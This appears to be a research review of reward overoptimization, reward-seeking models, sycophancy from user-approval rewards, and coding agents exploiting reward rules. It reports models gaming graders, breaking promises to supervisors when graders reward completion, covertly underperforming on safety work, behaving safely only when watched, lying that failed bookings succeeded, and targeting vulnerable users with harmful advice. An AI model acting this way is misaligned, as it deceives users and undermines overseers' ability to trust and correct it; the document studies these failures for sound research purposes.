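A larger policy made little difference to where the decline began. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

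Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up the question that Gao and colleagues left open, of how much further a developer can safely train with more comparisons. In their theoretical model, every possible answer has an independent quality drawn from a bell curve with spread σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The best a policy can do is therefore to pick the best of those 2M answers, and the expected quality of the best of many random draws grows very slowly with their number. A limit K on the KL divergence caps the gain separately. Together these give

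gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. It follows that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3.

Aouad and colleagues then repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with newer models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached. For the smallest proxies, a linear function of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1 per cent for a linear function of M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to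 3.6.

The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. A line in log M fitted the smallest proxies almost as well, and slightly better when the labels contained random errors. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so the rule for setting K remains untested in reinforcement learning, where developers would most want to use it.

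Their theory also shows that a shortage of comparisons does not in itself make quality fall. The ideal reward model in their proof gives an average score to any answer it has no information about, so optimising against it can stop helping but never does harm. A real reward model, however, gives some unfamiliar answers very high scores, and the policy learns to produce them. Aouad and colleagues point to earlier work in which more pessimistic scoring, or combining several reward models, reduced the damage.

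### Stopping early and refreshing the reward model

The obvious remedy is to stop training when the gold score peaks. That score is available in the experiments, but a developer working with real people doesn't have it and must estimate the peak from earlier runs or pay for fresh human judgements during training. Earlier runs are a reasonable guide only if the method stays the same, because best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning differ so much in how far they move the outputs from those of the starting model.

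A KL penalty is a more automatic method, which subtracts an amount from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. It made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance, so it worked like early stopping. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their training algorithm already limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. That limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

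Instead of stopping, a developer can collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers, train a new reward model on them and continue. The new model's training data then include the unusual answers that the old one scored wrongly. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of using k reward models in succession, each covering an equal part of the total distance, if α and β stayed the same. The final gold score would be βd log k higher than with one reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score returns to zero at d = 7.4 with one reward model, but would be 5.1 at that distance with four. They did not test this prediction, which cannot hold for arbitrarily many reward models because each would cover a very short distance, where the formula fails.

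In the nearest experiment, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody (*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*). Rewarding only coherence tends to make such a model's playing repetitive. They added a second network that learned to tell the model's playing from real music and kept learning as the model changed. They then rewarded the model for passing as real as well as for coherence. Its playing became more varied and more harmonically coherent, both in simulation and in sessions with expert musicians. This supports updating the reward as the policy changes, but the second network learned from existing music rather than new human judgements, so the experiment does not test the calculation by Gao and colleagues.

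New comparisons do not help when the people making them make the same mistake each time. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A new reward model trained on judgements by the same viewers, from the same camera angle, would probably reward the same trick. Their experiments could not capture this problem because the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

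### When the policy learns about its grader

Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might not hold for policies capable enough to manipulate the reward model, which the GPT-3 models were not. The training data of newer models includes a great deal of text about how developers train and grade them. When asked for a random odd number, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training came across a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. It reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

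Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking when its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows the designers' wishes behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the designers want.

To separate them, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader prefers one way of writing Python code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Neither style is better, so any difference in how the two copies write shows whose preference the model follows. The researchers left the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model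 might recognise a test and respond to that instead.

They applied the method to successive versions of o3 from a single reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to follow the grader rose from early to late in the run, though more clearly in some tests than in others. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed little over the run. The increase was therefore specific to graders rather than a general rise in responsiveness to instructions.

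Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete its task without using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
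|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and it matters more than the separate rates because both sets of documents cut the earlier version's promise-breaking well below its original level, probably by drawing attention to honesty. In the later version, good behaviour depended heavily on whether the grader appeared to reward it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a similar pattern in a test where the model was pressured to falsify regulatory reports.

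Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party (users, graders or OpenAI's leadership), and on short Python tasks the method identified the right party each time. In a version of the same model that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. These checks make it less likely that the o3 result came from the particular documents used, although an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could still favour one party.

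*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The study was a project for a training course and covered one family of models. Olmo 3 may encode less knowledge about graders than o3, or its reinforcement learning may have been too limited, but nobody has yet tested either explanation.

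OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a different problem, in which a model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. There too, the gap grew during reinforcement learning.

### Why varied training may not help

*Physics of RL*, an analysis of a simple mathematical model, suggests that training on a wider range of tasks could make reward-seeking more likely, even though it is a natural way to keep any single trick from working everywhere. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on every task, so training strengthens it every time, whereas a trick for passing one kind of coding test earns reward only on that kind of test. In this model, enough variety in the tasks makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

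Experiments on large models have not yet settled whether this happens in practice. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common. These measurements would let researchers test the prediction about varied training.

Adding tasks on which the grader and the designers disagree may not work either. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly anticipates the grader gets full reward on those tasks too, so training has nothing to correct. People can at least see that an overoptimized policy's answers are worse. But in the controlled experiments in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models learned shortcuts, such as behaving safely only when a situation resembled a test or altering a score field they had access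 to, and in some cases ordinary performance stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also became harder to remove once the model had learned them.

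## User approval as a reward: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI used these marks as an extra reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call such a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users or praises them when its designers want it to correct them, add a caveat or disagree.

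### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

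OpenAI trains these updates with several reward signals, which score qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes, including the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, better use of memory from past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

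Adding a new reward can weaken the influence of an old one, even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction one point above an agreeable answer, and the approval signal scores the agreeable answer two points above the correction. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight and the approval signal has 20, the correction wins by 0.4 points. At 60 and 40 per cent, the agreeable answer wins by 0.2. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not give its weights.

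Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the update for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that teams that examined the update reached a simpler conclusion, that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. None of these accounts compares models trained with and without each change, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

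### Why the tests looked good

Before a launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, checked it for safety, had experienced staff talk to it, and offered it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how different groups respond to different versions. The results of the fixed tests generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

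The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. These reflect much the same kind of approval as the new reward, so the test could not reveal a bias in that reward, just as testing on the same mixture hid the error in the example of the 100 measurements. Users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, but neither result shows whether its advice was good.

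OpenAI says that in hands-on tests, some staff felt HH's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, OpenAI launched HH because the numbers were good, a decision it later called wrong. After the launch, a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

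### How a slight preference becomes a habit

People sometimes approve of agreement more than accuracy. Suppose that 55 per cent of users who hold a mistaken belief prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them. In a sample of 100 comparisons, there is about a one-in-seven chance that most will favour the correction, and a reward model trained on that sample would favour the better answer. With 10,000 comparisons, the random error in the 55 per cent falls to half a percentage point, and the reward model almost certainly learns to favour agreement. The extra data gives a more precise estimate of what users approve of, not of which answer is better.

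Training then magnifies the preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of reinforcement learning in which the probability of each answer is multiplied by e^(βr) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55 per cent preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. If all agreeing answers score 0.2 more than all corrections, the model agrees with the mistaken belief this often:

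| Before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 20% | 23% | 40% | 65% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 6.9% |

At β = 10, a model that agreed with users half the time before training ends up agreeing far more than 55 per cent of the time, the share of users who wanted it to. The change is much smaller for a model that almost never agreed before training because it strongly favoured the same factual answer whatever the user believed. Training then has few agreeing answers to strengthen.

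The same human judgements can reduce sycophancy on some questions and increase it on others. Shapira and colleagues took a set of questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

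They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, because raters favour what they already believe. They did not test this, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on ChatGPT usually come from the person who asked the question.

### How much people favour agreement

Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Newer measurements are more mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices between answers. A language model judged how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which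 they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who chose | Gap overall | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three collections, the most common result was a tie. Much of the preference for agreement was harmless because it appeared where the user was right. But Chatbot Arena, the collection most like ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had by far the largest gap on moral claims that called for correction. Its overall gap rose from 7.8 points when the stakes for the user were low to 16.3 points when they were high. The source of approval data matters as well as the amount. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that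 a collection full of valid claims could teach a model that agreement earns reward in general.

The results support OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The profiles described invented people and the questions were designed to invite agreement, so the figure does not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

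### Sycophancy before preference training

Approval data cannot be the only source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

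*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) finds that two behaviours arise at different stages of training. Models that had only been through pretraining already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor. They rarely abandoned a correct answer because the user objected, but this behaviour appeared in every model with further training. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that pretrained models gave up correct answers in 59 to 78 per cent of cases. The difference may be due to the simulated users, who made up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals in Yang and colleagues' study, whereas those in Yao and colleagues' study only said that they doubted the answer.

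These findings weaken the claim that human preferences created the problem, but they are less informative about the April update. The open models learned from fixed collections of preferences, while OpenAI added a reward based on its own users' reactions to a model already in service. Meta has published a more relevant comparison, between the same model with and without that kind of reward.

### A live test with heart reactions

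Users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave a heart, called a Love reaction, on an answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these reactions from a million examples. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, varying only the weight on this reward and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

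| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, and in one conversation it kept saying goodbye while the user typed gibberish. Both models trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and safety scores also fell.

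This differs from the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues studied, where the proxy score rose while the score it was meant to predict fell. Here the reward model predicted well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of Love reactions, and that rate rose when Han and colleagues trained a model to increase those scores. Predicting Love reactions more accurately would not have prevented the loss of helpfulness. The helpfulness score is also only an approximation of what the designers wanted, because it came from another reward model, trained on the judgements of paid annotators.

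Han and colleagues still consider the reactions useful. People whose first day on Meta AI included a higher share of hearts were more likely to be using it the following week, though this correlation does not show that hearts measured better answers. They favour the weight of 0.1, which gained hearts with a smaller loss of helpfulness and without the repeated goodbyes. The size of that gain is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 19 per cent. As with the shifted measurements, a biased source can be worth using at a low weight, but choosing the weight requires another measure of what the designers want.

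### Simulated users who rewarded harmful answers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which approval was the whole reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, then used the new version for the next round. A company could do the same with real users by repeatedly retraining and redeploying its model, much as Cursor does with its coding assistant.

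Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In conversations resembling therapy, users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or gamble, and the model learned to give it. In another setting, the model had to book flights or restaurant tables with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the error and disliked being told about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

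Few real people would approve of encouragement to steal, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users and gave them harmful advice, while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. This earns more reward than treating all users alike, because most users disapprove of harmful advice but a few reward it.

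At first, the model could identify easily influenced users from notes describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Further experiments left out these descriptions and used equal numbers of easily influenced users and others. When the notes differed only in saying that one group liked red and the other blue, the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When the notes and opening messages were identical, it relied on what users said later in the conversation, and behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with easily influenced users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

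The model that had learned to target 2 per cent of users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the tests did not reveal the targeting. An average over ordinary users would also hide it, since 98 per cent of them saw nothing wrong.

The experiments show that a small group of users who reward harm can be enough for a model to learn harmful behaviour. The result does not depend on one model, since Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour. But Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiments cannot show how common such users are or how strongly real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would encourage this behaviour. They acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, including the booking tool that never works.

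### Adding safety data and vetoing bad examples

Williams and colleagues tried mixing established safety examples into the approval data. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the method was working. A likely reason is that the safety examples involved different requests, so the model could learn to answer those well and still give harmful advice to the users who rewarded it.

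The researchers' other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter. Three used a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point harm scale, and the fourth used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

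In the booking task, vetoes stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The veto model often failed to flag this, although its input included the tool's error messages and instructions that hiding them from the user was deceptive. Users might never notice this steering, whereas they would soon have discovered that a booking had failed.

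The filter failed differently in the therapy and political conversations. It removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained, because it was still trained to imitate the remaining conversations that users approved of.

Han and colleagues found a similar problem at Meta. Users rarely reacted to a refusal with a heart, even when it was justified, so the reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Filtering such cases out of its training data helped only marginally. The team kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward to counter the bias.

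### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI continued to use feedback, reasoning that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It said it would revise how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

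The rollback only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, released in late March and known as GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not revert to an earlier version because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI addressed sycophancy more directly in GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. In early tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common in the fast model than in GPT-4o for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users.

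These are large improvements, and the second set comes from real use. But OpenAI does not say whether the graders that measured sycophancy differed from the one that supplied the reward. If they were the same, some of the improvement could come from answers that the grader scores as less sycophantic but that are not. Shapira and colleagues raise this problem about a similar remedy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. In the 55 per cent example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the bias. The penalty works only if a detector can recognise agreement, including tacit agreement, and training may favour answers that the detector misjudges.

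Outside evidence also suggests improvement, though on a slightly different measure. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that a further update in October cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Later models had therefore improved on it, but these results don't show how much the new reward and the stricter launch reviews each contributed.

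Some users disliked the change and found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI made it warmer and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to an announcement quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. The withdrawn April update had done well on measures that included whether users returned each day.

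## A coding assistant that exploited the rule for discarding data

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI assistant called Composer, which reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code. In March 2026 the company reported that it was training Composer on its users' reactions, a method it calls real-time RL. At first, Cursor discarded every example in which Composer had made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for discarded examples.

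### Training on live use

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts what users did into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs its tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

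Coding models are usually trained on simulated projects, which can reproduce a computer more easily than the person directing the work. Live training avoids having to model that person. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest and were published without margins of error. The first two measure the kind of reaction that the training rewards, so, like the thumbs-up ratings in OpenAI's A/B test, they could fail to reveal a bias in the reward.

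Cursor had already used the method on Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion is worth

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

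so the model does best to show nothing when p is below 25 per cent. The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), while users saw far fewer unwanted ones. Here Cursor wanted the model to have a way of scoring zero. In Composer it created one by accident.

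### Why a broken tool call paid off

Composer opens files and runs commands by writing requests in a fixed format, called tool calls. Cursor left out of training the cases where the format was wrong and the tool couldn't run, which sounds like ordinary data cleaning.

Suppose, for illustration, that a success scores +1, a failure −1 and a discarded example 0. An attempt that succeeds with probability p then has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1.

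| Chance of success | Trying | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |

At p = 0.3, a broken call is worth 0 and an honest attempt is worth −0.4. The model does better by breaking the call whenever p is below 0.5.

Training can make broken calls more common even though examples containing them are discarded and don't change the weights. This happens because failed attempts remain in the data. Each one makes the model less likely to attempt that kind of task, and so makes everything else it might do, including a broken call, more likely.

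A model that exploits the rule can complete fewer tasks yet have a higher measured success rate. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of success on each of 60 tasks and a 30 per cent chance on each of another 40. If it tries them all, it completes 66 on average. If it breaks its calls on the 40 hard tasks, it completes only 54 on average, but its success rate on the examples that Cursor keeps rises from 66 to 90 per cent.

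Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. With the illustrative rewards, a broken call now earns −1, so an attempt with any chance of success has a higher expected reward.

The penalty has to be large enough. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes training a model on office tasks, such as handling email and calendars, with another language model doing part of the grading. The grader was too lenient about malformed tool calls. One run earned full reward although the software had rejected 90 calls in 144 turns, and two training steps later 94.3 per cent of all turns contained a rejected call. The developers first subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each error, but never let the reward fall below zero, so a run that was already going to score zero lost nothing by making more errors. Training deteriorated again, and did so once more after they shortened the runs. Training was stable for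 the 100 steps they report once they ended each run, with zero reward, at its first malformed call. They had kept the earlier safeguards, so the last change may not be the only reason for the improvement.

### Questions in place of edits

Composer also learned to avoid being scored without breaking anything. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it began asking the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits.

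This failure is harder to correct than the first because Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. A broken call is never useful, so a developer can always penalise it. But a flat penalty on questions would also discourage useful ones, and would not make asking depend on whether the request was ambiguous. With the illustrative rewards and a penalty of 0.2 per question, the model would ask whenever its chance of success was below 40 per cent, even if the request was clear but difficult.

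Jackson and colleagues say that, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and that the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. They noticed the problem because they were monitoring how often Composer edited code, separately from the reward. They changed the reward and the editing rate stabilised, but they do not give the new formula.

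The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes other habits that Cursor caught by monitoring a later model, which was trained in simulated Cursor sessions. The model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use no tools except the terminal. Cursor added rewards to correct such behaviour as it appeared. It also tests whether the model edits code when the user has only asked a question.

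### When the model produces the data

Composer's behaviour determines which examples Cursor collects and which of them the rule rejects. The rule therefore works as part of the reward, and training can teach the model to get its own examples rejected. Filtering X-rays or web pages is different, because removing them from a training set does not change which patients a hospital scans or what people wrote online.

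Researchers have run into the same problem with answers that are too long. Developers usually set a maximum length and cut off any answer that reaches it. A cut-off answer has no final result, so it scores zero even if the reasoning was sound. Some developers drop these answers from training to avoid penalizing sound reasoning.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares ways of doing this. The developers trained a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training made an answer more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below. Suppose 4 answers are right, 4 are wrong and 8 are cut off. The table gives each answer's reward minus the average, before rescaling.

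| Treatment of cut-off answers | Right | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Drop, but include in the average | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Drop altogether | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

When the developers dropped cut-off answers altogether, accuracy rose among the answers that finished, but a growing share did not finish, and overall accuracy fell. The developers thought this looked like "a form of reward hacking". Including the dropped answers in the average gave intermediate results, as the table would suggest, because finishing then earns a positive score on average. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, which cuts off few answers, all three methods reached the same accuracy on a mathematics competition.

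This is the closest published parallel to Composer's broken calls, though the model may not have been avoiding problems it was likely to get wrong. Longer reasoning may simply be right more often when it finishes, and this rule doesn't penalize it when it is cut off. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in coding models. The more cut-off answers the researchers dropped, the faster answers grew towards the length limit, and performance rose quickly and then declined.

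A coding agent may also hit the limit because it is repeating the same steps. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns, without giving figures, that discarding these runs removes the examples that would teach the agent to stop looping, so the problem can become more frequent.

### When dropping samples helps

In other experiments, the better way to handle cut-off answers depended on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared dropping them with penalising them at four successive limits. At 8,000 tokens, where about 30 per cent of answers were too long at the start, dropping them clearly helped. The benefit shrank at 16,000 and had nearly vanished at 24,000. At 32,000, penalising them worked better, scoring 48.0 per cent against 45.1 on one coding benchmark and 71.4 against 70.2 on a mathematics competition. A short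 limit cuts off many sound answers, so penalising them adds a lot of error to the reward. When the limit is generous, a model that doesn't finish has more often done something wrong.

That explanation does not fit all the evidence. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) also found that dropping over-long answers helped a lot with a limit of 8,000 tokens and little with a limit of 20,000. But in models that had already been fine-tuned, it reduced the share of over-long answers that repeated themselves without ending, the opposite of what we would expect from the warning about looping agents. The difference may lie in the tasks, since this study trained models to write a single answer and the other trained them to work through many turns with tools.

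In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code over several turns. They discarded any run containing a turn with neither a complete piece of code nor a final answer. Training became stable, whereas ordinary training on the same task had collapsed. By the argument about Composer, the model should have learned to produce these incomplete turns on hard problems. But the turns were mostly accidents, in which unfamiliar tool output led the model to write improbable text, and learning from them caused very large updates.

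Their scoring method may also have helped. It compares each run with others on the same problem, so an average attempt at a hard problem scores about zero, the same as a dropped run. The model could gain only by spoiling a run that was already going worse than average for that problem. A live request to Composer normally gets one answer, with no others to compare it with, so it probably lacks this protection.

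Developers can also drop samples more selectively. Li and colleagues got their best results by dropping a random share of the cut-off answers that were not repetitive and keeping the rest. *SearchArt* (2026), on training search agents, penalises redundant and unproductive tool use instead of dropping every over-long run. *CUA-Gym* (2026) splits long runs into overlapping pieces, because dropping them would lose the late turns that decide success or failure. In its own small tests, Cursor saw no benefit from dropping over-long runs, and it kept them when it trained Composer 2.

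### Whether real users expose cheating sooner

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more flaws to exploit, since any step between the user's action and the reward may contain one. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will complain, so each attempt to cheat alerts the developers to a flaw.

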